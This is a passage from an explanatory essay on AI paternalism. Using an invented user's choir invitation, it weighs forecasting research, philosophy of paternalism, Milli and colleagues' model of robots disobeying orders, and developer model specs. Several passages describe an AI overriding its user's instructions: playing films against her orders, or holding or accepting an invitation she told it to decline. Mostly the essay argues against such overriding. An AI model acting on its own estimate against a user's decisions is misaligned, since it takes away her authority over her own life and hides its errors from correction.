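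The model's choices predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The model agreed with a given person about 66 per cent of the time (a correlation of 0.33), while two people agreed with each other about 61 per cent of the time (a correlation of 0.22). When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they repeated their own choice only 74 per cent of the time, so even perfect knowledge of someone's taste would not predict all her answers.

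The model did better because it answered more consistently than people do and usually picked the life that most people preferred (in 86 per cent of cases, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate). Another person's choice is a worse guide because it reflects that person's own tastes and lapses of attention. But the researchers also estimate that in a typical pair of lives, a fifth of people truly preferred the less popular one. The model would be wrong about those people whenever it picked the more popular one. Its advantage did not come from learning about the individual, and telling it a person's age, sex, family situation and answers to eight questions about attitudes did not meaningfully improve its predictions.

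The weight the model gave to a longer life, relative to income, depended on whether it reasoned before answering. It was about 1.4 times the weight people gave when the model answered immediately, and about 2.3 times when it reasoned first. Only the second difference was clearly more than chance. Reasoning also made the model slightly better at predicting which life people would choose, so an AI can get better at predicting people's choices while getting worse at judging how much they value things such as longevity.

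Abdel Haq and colleagues say they cannot yet tell whether the model has learned people's preferences or their biases. Nobody in the study had lived the lives in the stories. If readers overestimated how miserable a stressful job would make them, a model that matched their judgements would make the same error.

An AI could also ask a language model how something would feel. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had ten models rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). People who did the same task in an earlier study rated gains and losses about equally strongly. When the models rated each amount separately, nearly all rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, gave large wins about 50 and equally large losses about −25.

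The ratings also depended on how the researchers presented the amounts. Marks and Vollberg describe the feeling as proportional to the amount raised to a power *ρ*. For the two models they studied most closely, *ρ* was between about 0.16 and 0.20 when the models rated each amount alone, which makes a £10 win feel only about one and a half times as good as a £1 win. When the models rated all the amounts together, *ρ* rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, and the larger win felt seven to ten times as good.

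The models rated how they themselves would feel, and might have answered differently if Marks and Vollberg had asked them to predict a user's feelings. The study also covers only small sums of money. But it gives Maya's assistant a reason to be careful with a number that a model produces when asked how a rehearsal would feel. If the number changes a great deal when an evening at home is on the same list, it depends more on how the question is asked than on what choirs are like. Marks and Vollberg warn against using such ratings in place of people's own forecasts where the two are known to differ.

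### Patients who cannot answer

Predictions of this kind would matter most for people who can no longer say what they want. When a patient is unconscious, relatives often have to judge which treatment she would choose, and they are often wrong. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would estimate her wishes from surveys of similar people. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* lists the characteristics they thought relevant, including age, education and religion. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* sets out the critics' objection that treatment should reflect the patient's own values and not correlations with her age or income.

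Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, suggested answering that objection by further training a language model on material about the patient herself, such as her emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires. They have not yet completed and tested a detailed prototype. The closest thing to one is the predictor in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which uses survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. It was up to 70.6 per cent accurate, which is about as accurate as relatives typically are, or better.

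Two of the people behind that predictor, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticised the personalised version. In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024), they argued that a language model would not understand the patient's reasons and might default to the most common view in its original training data. The second worry is serious for patients with unusual values, who would benefit most from a personalised predictor. Other critics point out that a model's answer can change with how politely the question is phrased, that people present a flattering version of themselves on social media, and that patients may not want anyone to search their private messages.

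Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply that a predictor should be compared with relatives, who also misjudge patients and are swayed by how a question is put. While they are still well, people could choose which data the predictor uses and correct its predictions. The model could also give reasons for relatives to check, such as an email in which the patient wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive in that state. Such an email is useful evidence whether or not the model understands it.

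Some critics also object that patients predict their future preferences badly. Earp and colleagues answer that this counts equally against living wills. They are right, but the problem also affects what a predictor's accuracy means. Researchers usually test predictors by asking healthy people what treatment they would want in an imagined illness. A predictor with a perfect score would reproduce those answers, including any based on the mistaken belief that life on dialysis is miserable. This may be the right aim if relatives want to respect what the patient would have said, but it is the wrong one if they want to know whether she would be glad to be alive.

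Maya can speak for herself, so her assistant has to decide how much to rely on what she has said, rather than guess what she would say.

### An estimate for Maya

A calculation can show what that decision depends on. Its numbers are invented, and enjoyment runs from 0 to 100. Newcomers similar to Maya average 65 for enjoyment of choirs like this one, with a standard deviation of 20. Maya predicts 35 for herself. The assistant assumes such forecasts are 10 points too low on average, so it corrects hers to 45. It also assumes the remaining errors in corrected forecasts have a standard deviation of 15. An evening at home is worth 50 to her.

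If the two sources err independently, the best way to combine them is to weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation:

weight of her word = (1/15²) ÷ (1/15² + 1/20²) = 0.64

estimate = 0.64 × 45 + 0.36 × 65 = 52.2

Maya's forecasts get almost two-thirds of the weight because they are less uncertain than a guess based on other people's experience. The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 12, smaller than that of either source. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve and Maya cares only about enjoyment, there is about a 57 per cent chance that she would prefer the choir. The assistant would still have to decide whether to do anything about her refusal.

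Without the assumed bias of 10 points, the estimate falls to 45.8 and the chance to about 36 per cent, so the same evidence now favours staying at home. The estimates for the choir and the evening at home are equal if her forecast is about 6.6 points too low, and published research does not show whether it is too low by more or less than that. On this scale, the London commuters' average error about their enjoyment would be about 3 points, but people's specific worries about talking to strangers would be too high by at least 16.

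The table shows how the result changes when the assistant alters one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Estimate for the choir | Chance that she would enjoy it more than an evening at home |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 | 57% |
| Her forecasts are not too low | 45.8 | 36% |
| Her forecasts are 3 points too low | 47.7 | 42% |
| Newcomers like her average 55 | 48.6 | 45% |
| Her past refusals count as a second forecast of 45 | 49.4 | 47% |
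| Her corrected forecasts miss by 30 points, not 15 | 58.8 | 70% |

An average of 55 could be realistic if the ratings came only from people who stayed in their choirs. The assistant should not count her past refusals as a second forecast, because she refused those invitations for the same reason that she now predicts 35. Doing so would count one expectation twice, which would be enough on its own to tip the result towards staying at home.

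The last row matters because Maya has never sung in a group, and forecasts about unfamiliar activities may miss by much more than 15 points. If hers miss by more than 20, the other newcomers' average gets more than half the weight, and the choir comes out ahead even if the assistant assumes her forecasts have no bias. So the assistant needs to know how widely her forecasts scatter as well as whether they tend to be too low.

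The best source for both numbers would be Maya's own earlier forecasts, compared with how she actually felt when each event happened. But ten comparisons with a scatter of 15 points would leave her average bias uncertain by almost 5 points (15/√10). If the measured bias were 10, the true bias could easily be 5, and correcting for a bias of 5 would still leave the evening at home slightly ahead.

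## When should an AI follow her judgement even if it thinks she is wrong?

Maya reads the invitation, says she would hate it, and tells her assistant to decline. The assistant thinks there is a 57 per cent chance that she would prefer the choir. It must decide whether to believe her forecast and whether to let her decide. Whether to believe her depends on the evidence, while whether to let her decide depends on whose choice it is, so the answer to one can be yes and the other no. A father may fully believe his six-year-old son when he says he would love to stay up until midnight, and still send him to bed. A doctor may be convinced that a patient will regret refusing an operation, and still not operate.

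The assistant can doubt Maya's forecast and tell her its own estimate without limiting her choice, because she can ignore the estimate. Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice for her own good. The assistant would be paternalistic only if it acted on its estimate against her instruction, for example by accepting on her behalf or by delaying her reply in the hope that she would change her mind.

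### Reasons to leave the decision to her

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. One of his reasons was that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders rely on general presumptions, and even a correct presumption may not fit a particular case. The assistant's average for newcomers who resemble Maya is such a presumption.

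The research on forecasts supports Mill only in part. Maya knows how tired she is on Thursdays, but she has never sung in a group. An assistant that has read ten years of her messages may also remember things about her circumstances that she has forgotten. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes in *Liberal AI* (2026) that Mill and Friedrich Hayek both based their case for freedom of choice on what the chooser knows. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a critical reply to Sunstein, warns that if people should choose freely because they know best, an AI that knows better removes the reason for letting them choose.

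That conclusion is premature, because enjoyment is only one of the things that matter to Maya's decision. An AI that predicts her enjoyment better than she does may still not know how much she values it compared with loyalty to a friend or keeping her voice private. Mill's argument can therefore hold even if forecasting improves a good deal. But it weakens as observers learn more, and it would fail if an observer knew everything relevant to her decision.

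Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), gives a reason that does not depend on who knows best. He compares a competent adult's authority over her own life to a state's sovereignty over its territory. A foreign government that seized a badly run ministry and ran it well would still have no right to be there. Similarly, if the assistant accepted the invitation for Maya and she had a wonderful evening, she could still object that the assistant had no right to accept. If she stopped objecting after enough wonderful evenings, she would be giving the assistant permission, which is hers to give. Feinberg's view is harder to accept when a single choice would destroy nearly everything else a person wants, and his critics concentrate on such cases.

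Mill also thought that people develop judgement by using it, as they develop muscles. Maya will learn nothing about choirs by refusing this one, but she might learn something about how she decides, for instance if she notices next spring that she has turned down every invitation since the autumn. If her assistant always chose for her, she wouldn't get this practice. The argument is strongest for small, frequent choices with quick results, and weak for choices a person can make only once.

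An AI has a reason for caution that Mill's meddling neighbours did not, because it can make the same mistake with everyone who uses it. Suppose 100,000 people in Maya's position use an assistant that assumes their forecasts are 10 points too low when they are really 5 points too low. On the figures used for Maya, it would steer all of them towards the choir, and they would enjoy their Thursdays about one point less on average than if they had stayed at home. None of them would notice a loss that small. If 100,000 colleagues advised them instead, the colleagues would also make mistakes, but in different directions, so some people would go and others would stay, and a researcher could compare the two groups. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, gives a similar reason for caution. Claude talks to so many people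 that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

Scale also has an advantage, because a developer who finds the error can correct it for everybody at once, whereas nobody can retrain 100,000 colleagues. But the developer has to look for the error, and that is hard if the assistant overrides everyone who disagrees, because there is then nobody whose different choice could show that the assistant is wrong.

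### The case for overriding people

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Sarah Conly defends paternalism, including by force of law, and argues for banning cigarettes. She starts from what people themselves want. Most smokers want a long and healthy life, yet they keep smoking despite the warnings on the packet. Psychologists have found that such failures are systematic, so better information and more effort will often not prevent them. Conly thinks that letting someone ruin her own plans, when we could easily prevent it, doesn't show her much respect. Societies already accept this reasoning when they require seat belts and prescriptions.

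Conly allows interference only if it serves the person's own long-term aims, it works, it does more good than harm, and no more efficient measure is available. The first condition is often hard for a law to meet because a law treats everyone alike, including the rare smoker who has thought it over and prefers cigarettes to extra years of life. An AI could meet it more easily. It might know from a woman's messages that she has tried to quit six times and cried after each relapse, and it could refuse to order cigarettes for her while ordering them for her neighbour. So the better an AI knows each person, the weaker the objection that paternalism is crude.

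Sunstein wants to use this precision while leaving people free to choose. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), he proposes "choice engines", AI systems that help consumers avoid internalities, the harm people do to their future selves. For example, someone who buys the cheapest refrigerator may lose more on electricity over ten years than she saved on the price. Sunstein expects such systems could save people money and time and protect their health. Because people care about different things, he insists on a high degree of freedom of choice. But in *Brave New World?* (2025), he allows that choice engines might require consumers to consider harm to other people, rather than only nudge them to do so.

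He also sees two dangers. Companies could use choice engines to exploit the biases the engines are supposed to correct. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also acknowledges that the engines may have biases of their own. If an assistant keeps Maya company on Thursday evenings and the firm that built it earns more the longer she talks to it, the assistant would be a poor judge of whether she should go out and sing.

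Asking people to decide everything themselves can also be paternalistic. Sunstein (2014), in *Requiring Active Choosing Is A Form of Paternalism*, argues that forcing a choice on someone who would rather not make it probably overrides her too. Leaving decisions to people therefore includes letting them delegate. If Maya has told her assistant to handle invitations without bothering her, sending her a questionnaire about each one goes against her wishes.

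Conly's argument is strong for cigarettes because the harm is grave, the evidence is overwhelming, and most smokers share the aim it appeals to. None of this holds for the choir. The assistant does not know that refusing conflicts with any of Maya's long-term aims, and it thinks it only slightly more likely than not that she would enjoy herself more if she accepted. Even someone who accepted all of Conly's reasoning would therefore have to tell the assistant to send the refusal.

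### The unsafe bridge

Philosophers distinguish soft paternalism, which interferes with uninformed or involuntary choices, from hard paternalism, which interferes with informed and voluntary ones. In the standard example of soft paternalism, which comes from Mill, a man is about to step onto a bridge that an official knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says the official may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

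Mill adds that if the bridge is risky but not certain to collapse, the official may warn the man but not hold him back, since only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too agitated or absorbed to think. If a calm adult hears the warning and still walks on, stopping him would be hard paternalism.

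If Maya refuses because she wrongly expects a solo, she is like the man at the bridge. The assistant can warn her that there is no solo without interfering. But suppose she is in a meeting with her phone off, and the choir will give the last place to someone else at noon. The assistant might then ask the choir to hold the place until the evening, although she told it to decline. This would be defensible soft paternalism, because she based her decision on a false belief and can still refuse that evening. If she learns that there is no solo and still refuses, accepting for her would be hard paternalism.

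A biased forecast is a less clear case. Suppose Maya has all the facts about the choir but underestimates how quickly her nerves would settle. If that error made her choice uninformed, an observer could override almost anyone and call it soft, because people mispredict their feelings all the time. The bridge suggests a stricter test. The man will agree that he was mistaken as soon as he looks at the rotten planks. Maya cannot look at anything that would show her how she will feel in November, and the assistant has only an estimate, which could be wrong. Her case resembles Mill's risky bridge, where the official may warn the man but not seize him.

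### A robot that does not always obey

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, give a mathematical argument against obeying every order. In their model, a person repeatedly gives a robot an order, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. Both want the same thing, namely whatever is best by the person's own values. She knows those values, but sometimes gives an order that does not serve them. The robot does not know them and has to infer them from her orders. The probability that she orders option *a* is

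P(*a*) ∝ exp(value of *a* / β)

where β describes how error-prone she is. If β is close to 0, she almost always orders the best option, and if it is very large, she orders at random.

Suppose Maya asks her assistant every Friday to put on either a comedy or a thriller. A comedy is worth 2 units more to her, and β is 2, so she asks for the comedy with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73 per cent. If the assistant always obeys, she loses an average of 0.27 × 2 = 0.54 units a week. An assistant that keeps track of her requests will eventually conclude that she prefers comedies, and will then avoid this loss by putting one on even when she asks for a thriller.

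Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, if its assumptions about the person are correct. Such a robot could always obey, so it disobeys only when it expects a better result. It obeys every order only if she never makes a mistake. If she makes more mistakes, the robot can eventually gain more for her, but it takes longer to learn what she values because her orders are less informative.

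The result can reverse if the assistant's model leaves out something she cares about. Suppose Maya never orders the wrong film. Her brother, who can't stand comedies, visits on three Fridays out of ten, and on those evenings a thriller is worth 6 units more to her than a comedy. Her orders are again about seven comedies to three thrillers. An assistant whose model leaves out her brother mistakes the thriller orders for slips and plays comedies instead, so she loses 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 units a week on average. She would lose nothing with an obedient assistant. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models were missing features also disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than if they had obeyed.

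Other errors in the model are less harmful. If the assistant also tracks the weather, which makes no difference to Maya, it may at first suppose that she likes thrillers when it rains. It will therefore obey more orders than it needs to, but after enough Fridays it will learn that the weather is irrelevant, and it still does better than an obedient assistant. A wrong value of β does not harm a robot that adopts whichever values make the person's past orders most probable, because the error scales all its estimates by the same factor and leaves its ranking of the options unchanged. But the theoretically best robot also relies on its prior assumptions about her, and a wrong β can mislead it about how far her orders should outweigh those assumptions.

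Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for a robot to notice that its model is missing something. The robot obeys the first ten orders, for example, and checks each one separately to see whether any values it can represent would make that order the best one. If it often finds none, it has probably overlooked something and should go on obeying. This worked in their simulations, which had ten options, but it would not show the assistant that it had overlooked Maya's brother. A taste for thrillers explains any single order for a thriller, so the assistant would pass the check and start overriding her.

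The model fits Maya's refusal of the choir less well than it fits her Fridays. It assumes that she knows what she values and errs at random, but fear would push all her forecasts about groups in the same direction. A robot that learned from her orders would take a lifetime of fearful refusals as evidence that she dislikes groups, and it would obey her. The model also counts only how good the outcome is and gives no value to her deciding for herself. It can therefore show how much obedience worsens the outcome, but not whether Feinberg is right that people are owed obedience. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually judge for themselves when to obey, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience. They give the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when she thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch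 it to manual by accident.

### What the developers want

Anthropic and OpenAI have published long descriptions of how their models should behave. Anthropic uses its constitution to train Claude, and admits that Claude does not always live up to it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

Anthropic asks Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it her way. Similarly, when someone plans something legal but very risky, Claude may express concern but should accept that the decision is hers. Anthropic also wants Claude to consider both a user's immediate interests and her long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic or assuming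 too much about what she "really" wants. She may rely on Claude in ways that she would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, similarly says that its models should help users make their own best decisions rather than steer them with an agenda. The models should also try to understand a user's goals, clarify her assumptions, and give critical feedback when appropriate. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record later changes. In September 2025, the company told models that act on a user's behalf to stay within a scope she has agreed to, explicitly or implicitly, and to prefer actions they can reverse. In October, it extended its guidance on self-harm to signs of delusion and mania, and discouraged models from saying things that could isolate people or make them emotionally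 dependent. In December, it added principles for users aged 13 to 17. In August 2026, it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as Maya's belief about the solo.

Under either document, the assistant should correct that belief and then decline the invitation if she still wants it to. Anthropic asks Claude to keep a user's flourishing in mind generally and relies on its judgement to do so without condescension, while OpenAI's additions on well-being deal with particular dangers and groups. Claude therefore has more room to mention that Maya has seemed lonely this autumn, which could be kind or presumptuous depending on how well it judges her. OpenAI's rule on acting without her consent is easier to apply, because Maya asked the assistant to decline the invitation and accepting it is plainly outside the agreed scope.

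Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that developers have concentrated on preventing harm and should also build systems that actively help people flourish. They recognise the risk of paternalism. A system could contain hidden assumptions about the good life, push everyone towards a narrow set of values, and present this as benevolence. To guard against this, they would let users and communities decide what the system should aim for. They call this consented guidance, and contrast it with technocratic imposition, where somebody else sets the goals. Under consented guidance, one person might choose an assistant that just follows instructions, and another might choose one that helps her develop over the long term.

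Consent helps, but it doesn't settle the hardest cases. Suppose that in January Maya asks her assistant to push her to try new things, and in September she tells it to decline an invitation to join a choir. The two instructions conflict. Her earlier request surely permits the assistant to remind her of what she said, but it does not obviously permit it to ignore her if she hears the reminder and repeats the order. She could have asked for that in January if she wanted it. Laukkonen and colleagues also give communities a say in what the system should aim at, and a community that values singing together may want something different from Maya. They expect defining and testing these targets to be central to future research. Until researchers have done this, an assistant that aims at Maya's flourishing has no agreed measure of success.

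### What shifts the answer

Maya's competence matters, but it depends on the decision and the moment. If she dictates her refusal at three in the morning with a high fever, the assistant should hold it until she is alert and well enough to confirm it. Children have less authority over their own choices, which is one reason OpenAI has separate principles for teenagers. But the assistant must not treat Maya's disagreement with it as a sign of incompetence, because then she would be free to decide only when she agreed.

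The most common reason to hesitate before following her judgement is that she may lack relevant facts, and this is usually the easiest problem to fix. The assistant should tell her anything she would clearly want to know before she decides. It should then accept her refusal as informed, even if its own estimate has not changed.

High stakes are harder to weigh. If the assistant is right about the choir, Maya misses a little enjoyment on Thursdays by refusing. If she told it to cancel a hospital appointment about a lump in her breast because she was sure the examination would be unpleasant, she could be right about the examination and still die. Feinberg holds that the graver and more lasting the possible harm, the surer others should be that a choice is voluntary before they allow it. Yet the gravest choices, such as whether to marry or accept chemotherapy, are also among the most personal,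 and an AI that gets one of them wrong does far more damage than one that picks a bad film. High stakes therefore give the assistant a good reason to make sure she understands what she is doing, but a much weaker reason to decide for her.

When Maya can easily change her mind, the assistant has little reason to resist her decision. If a choir takes new members every month, she can say no in September and still join in October if she regrets it. If it admits singers only once every three years, the assistant has more reason to check that she knows this before sending her reply. Reversibility also limits what the assistant may do against her wishes. Holding a message for an hour so that she can reread it interferes much less than deleting it.

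When a choice affects other people, the assistant can object to it without appealing to Maya's own good. Suppose she has joined after all, has come down with flu, and asks the assistant to book a taxi to a rehearsal with several singers in their eighties. She may be right that she will enjoy the evening. The assistant still has good reason to object, and perhaps to refuse to book the taxi, because the other singers have not agreed to the risk of catching flu.

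## How can an AI help her find a mistake and leave the decision to her?

The decision about the choir is Maya's, but her forecast may be wrong, and her assistant can help her check it before declining the invitation on her behalf. It can do this in several steps, each of which can reveal a different kind of error. She can stop at any point, and for an ordinary invitation the first question or two will usually be enough.

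### Asking, then telling

The assistant should begin by asking Maya what she expects, with a question such as "What do you picture on the first evening?" She may mention the solo, which would reveal a false assumption. Her answer may also show that she dreads walking into a room full of strangers more than singing, or that she is refusing out of loyalty to a friend. If so, her refusal doesn't depend on a forecast, and the assistant should send it. "Are you worried about singing alone?" is a worse question because it could give her a worry she didn't have. Asking her to justify herself is also risky, since guided questions about what went through her mind have worked better than requests for reasons.

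The assistant should also ask for a number at this stage and record it. Maya says 35 out of 100. Anything the assistant tells her later could influence her forecast, and after a rehearsal she would probably misremember it.

Next, the assistant can supply the missing fact. If Maya expects a solo, it tells her there isn't one and asks whether that changes her answer. If she still refuses, the false belief was not her only reason. The assistant should choose facts because she would want to know them, whether they favour joining or not. If the choir expects members to give up two weekends a term for concerts, the assistant should tell her that too, even though it may put her off.

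Questions work only if Maya already has a view to report. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that AI agents tend to treat people as experts on what they want, and so rely too much on questions. People can say at once how much they would pay for hiking boots, but they may have to see several pairs before they know which style they like. If they have never heard of lug depth, which affects the ground a boot can safely cross, they can't have a preference about it until somebody explains it. Maya can say whether Thursdays suit her, but she may have to hear an alto part before she knows whether she would like to sing one. She might need an explanation to choose between a choir that reads from scores and one that learns by ear.

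Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and state their preferences about ten of its features. Everyone asked for examples or an explanation at least once. Participants could state a preference in 85 per cent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 per cent after an explanation. The researchers counted any preference a participant wrote down, so the study does not show whether these preferences would have lasted or led anyone to a sweater she liked.

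They then had five language models recommend clothes, films and books to simulated shoppers. Each shopper had a target, an item that a real customer had bought or rated highly. The model talked to the shopper for up to five turns and recommended five items, and it succeeded if she picked the target. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded only 28 per cent of the time, although it scored 94 per cent when it received all her preferences at the start. The best result was 56 per cent, by GPT-5.2 for clothes. No model developed more than 54 per cent of the shoppers' preferences on average, and none explained technical features. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said.

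Some of this failure follows from the study's design, because the simulated shoppers could not form certain preferences without an explanation. Newer models may also do better, and fuller descriptions of the examples raised GPT-4.1 mini's success rate from 36 to 46 per cent. A deeper limitation is that every simulated shopper had a fixed correct answer from the start, so a model could not talk her into wanting something else. Maya has no fixed answer, so the examples her assistant chooses could shape the preference it is trying to discover.

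Reports from people like her are examples too, and they can help her see that she is applying a theory about herself that doesn't fit choirs. The assistant should tell her how widely the reports vary and include newcomers who left as well as those who stayed. She can then consider which group she resembles, and she may know something relevant that the assistant doesn't.

### Imagining the whole evening

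Maya may have all the facts and still be thinking mainly of the moment when other people hear her voice. Imagining the evening in more detail can reveal what she has left out. Kardas, Schroeder and O'Brien tested this in *Keep Talking* with 100 pairs of strangers. Each pair talked by video for five minutes. Participants then predicted, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they would enjoy each five-minute stretch of another 20 minutes. Before making their predictions, half the pairs wrote down what they expected to talk about in each stretch.

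Participants who did not list topics expected their enjoyment to fall by about 0.33 points per stretch, compared with 0.11 for those who did. Enjoyment actually rose slightly in both groups, by 0.08 and 0.10 points per stretch respectively. Listing topics halved the error in the predicted trend, but it reduced the proportion of pairs who expected a decline only from 86 to 76 per cent. About a third of pairs in each group experienced a decline.

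The exercise did not noticeably change how enjoyment developed during the conversations. This suggests that it improved the forecasts but not the conversations themselves, which is the effect an assistant should aim for.

But these participants had already talked to their partner for five minutes and mostly had to think of more topics. Maya has never been to a rehearsal, so somebody would have to tell her what one is like. More detail can also mislead, as when healthy people who thought more broadly about illness became even more pessimistic. The assistant would be promoting the choir if it described only the final chord of a concert, so it should tell her the order of events and let her imagine the whole evening, from leaving work to getting home, including the ten minutes when the conductor rehearses only the tenors. She should then imagine an evening at home in the same detail, because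 she may be picturing herself with a good book and forgetting that she would also have laundry to do.

### Encouragement and practice

Maya might now raise her forecast to 48 and still feel unable to go. Reassurance often does little to change this. In *People are surprisingly hesitant to reach out to old friends*, Aknin and Sandstrom (2024) had 453 people write a short message to someone they had lost touch with, would be happy to contact, and believed would like to hear from them. The researchers encouraged everyone to send the message. They also told some people to think how much they would appreciate such a message themselves, and others to ignore any second thoughts. Only 28 per cent sent their message, and neither instruction made a reliable difference.

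In another study, with 604 people, the researchers told some participants that their friend would probably appreciate the message more than they expected, and that it didn't oblige anyone to reply. Of these participants, 35 per cent sent a message, compared with 33 per cent of those who wrote one without this reassurance and 42 per cent of those who hadn't written one beforehand. All these differences could be due to chance.

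A friendly signal from a stranger may not be enough to get people talking either. In *The Nudge Effect of "Happy to Chat" Badges*, Yen, Jang and colleagues (2026) showed 1,738 adults in England pictures of strangers, some of whom wore a "Happy to Chat" badge. The badge made its wearers seem friendlier and more interested in talking, but did not reliably make people more willing to start a conversation with them.

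Practice worked better. Aknin and Sandstrom had 194 people on a university campus spend three minutes either messaging current friends or browsing social media, and then encouraged all of them to contact an old friend. Of those who practised, 53 per cent did so, compared with 31 per cent of the others. Practice may have made sending a message feel easier. But those who practised had also received about one reply on average before deciding, and a warm reply may have encouraged them instead.

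All these participants had said they would be happy to reconnect, so getting more of them to write helped them do something they wanted. Maya, however, has said she does not want to join. If practice made her more likely to join without making her forecast more accurate, it would not have helped her find a mistake.

A longer study, *Talking to strangers* (Sandstrom, Boothby and Cooney, 2022), measured expectations as well as behaviour. Every day for a week, participants in a scavenger hunt had to find someone who fitted a description, such as wearing a hat or drinking a coffee (British Psychological Society, *Why you should talk to strangers*), and talk to them for a few minutes. A comparison group only observed strangers. By the end of the week, according to Aknin and Sandstrom, those who had talked to strangers worried less about rejection and were more confident that they could start and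 sustain a conversation. These changes lasted at least another week.

According to PsyPost's *Psychology researchers find that a simple talking to strangers intervention is surprisingly effective*, the researchers also concluded that practice made people's predictions about future conversations more accurate. This is good evidence for small, repeated trials, each of which does little harm if it goes badly. It is weaker evidence about choirs, where a newcomer has to spend a whole evening with the same people and sing, which she may never have done in public.

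### A trial she can end

Maya could go to one rehearsal with her colleague and leave at the break if she wanted to. She would find out how singing in the group feels, which could reveal an error that no conversation can. She could also compare the evening with what she had predicted when she was tired or anxious.

The assistant can estimate what this is worth from its earlier figures. It expects Maya's average enjoyment of the choir to be 52.2, with a standard deviation of 12, and an evening at home is worth 50 to her. If she joined on that estimate alone, she would gain an average of 2.2 points an evening. That average already allows for the 43 per cent chance that she would be committed to a choir she enjoyed less than her evenings at home.

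If a trial revealed her true enjoyment, she could avoid that outcome by joining only if it was above 50. There is a 57 per cent chance that it is, and in those cases the choir beats an evening at home by 10.4 points on average. In the other cases she stays at home and gains nothing. The expected gain is therefore about 0.57 × 10.4, or 6 points an evening. The same result follows from the standard formula, in which Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z*, and φ(*z*) is the height of the curve at *z*:

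*z* = (52.2 − 50) / 12 = 0.18

expected gain = 2.2 × Φ(*z*) + 12 × φ(*z*) = 2.2 × 0.573 + 12 × 0.392 ≈ 6.0

The trial is valuable because the assistant is so uncertain. If its standard deviation were 5 points instead of 12, the trial's expected gain would be only 3.3, not much more than the 2.2 from joining straight away.

A trial can be worthwhile even if the assistant is wrong about Maya's bias. Without the assumed bias of 10 points, the assistant's estimate for the choir fell to 45.8, which favoured staying at home. But a trial that revealed her true enjoyment would still gain her about 3 points an evening on average, because she might be one of the people who love it. She and the assistant can disagree about whether she would enjoy the choir and still agree that it is worth trying for one evening.

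However, she can't tell exactly how much she would enjoy the choir from one evening, because the conductor may be ill or the choir may be learning its dullest piece. If a single rehearsal typically differs from her long-run average by 15 points, the expected gain is about 4.2 points after one trial evening, instead of 6, and about 5.3 after four.

With these figures, a single evening should get 39 per cent of the weight in a new estimate, and the earlier estimate should get the rest. If Maya rated her first rehearsal at 48, the new estimate would be 0.39 × 48 + 0.61 × 52.2 = 50.6. She would have reason to go again, even though she had enjoyed the rehearsal slightly less than an evening at home. If nerves usually make newcomers' first evenings worse than their later ones, she could still come to like rehearsals after a first rating in the low forties. But novelty can also make a first evening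 more enjoyable than the ones that follow.

Being free to leave can also lead people to leave too soon. In another experiment, Kardas and colleagues let pairs of students decide how long to go on talking when the only alternative was to sit in silence. The students chose to talk for less time than they would have most enjoyed, even if they said they wanted to enjoy themselves. Maya might similarly leave the choir at the break and miss the half she would have liked more. The assistant can tell her beforehand that first impressions are unreliable and suggest that she decide after two rehearsals. It shouldn't arrange things so that she can't leave, because the trial would then be a commitment.

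Afterwards, the assistant should ask her again, preferably on the way home and once more a few days later. "How was it?" is a better question than "Wasn't that nicer than you feared?" The assistant should show her the original forecast only after she has rated the evening, so that it doesn't influence her answer. If she rates the evening at 40, her forecast of 35 was nearly right. If she rates it at 70, she has one case in which her dread of unfamiliar groups misled her.

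If Maya declines the trial, the assistant should send her refusal and drop the subject. It shouldn't treat her unwillingness as a sign of fear, or make the same suggestion a week later in a more appealing form. A new fact may justify another message, for example that the choir has moved to a day she has said she prefers. She can also tell the assistant whether to mention similar invitations in future.

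### When her agreement proves little

Suppose Maya says no at first, talks to the assistant for fifteen minutes, and then says she would probably love the choir. Her new answer doesn't confirm that she was mistaken, though the assistant may think it does. The assistant led her to that answer, and might have done so even if she had been right at first.

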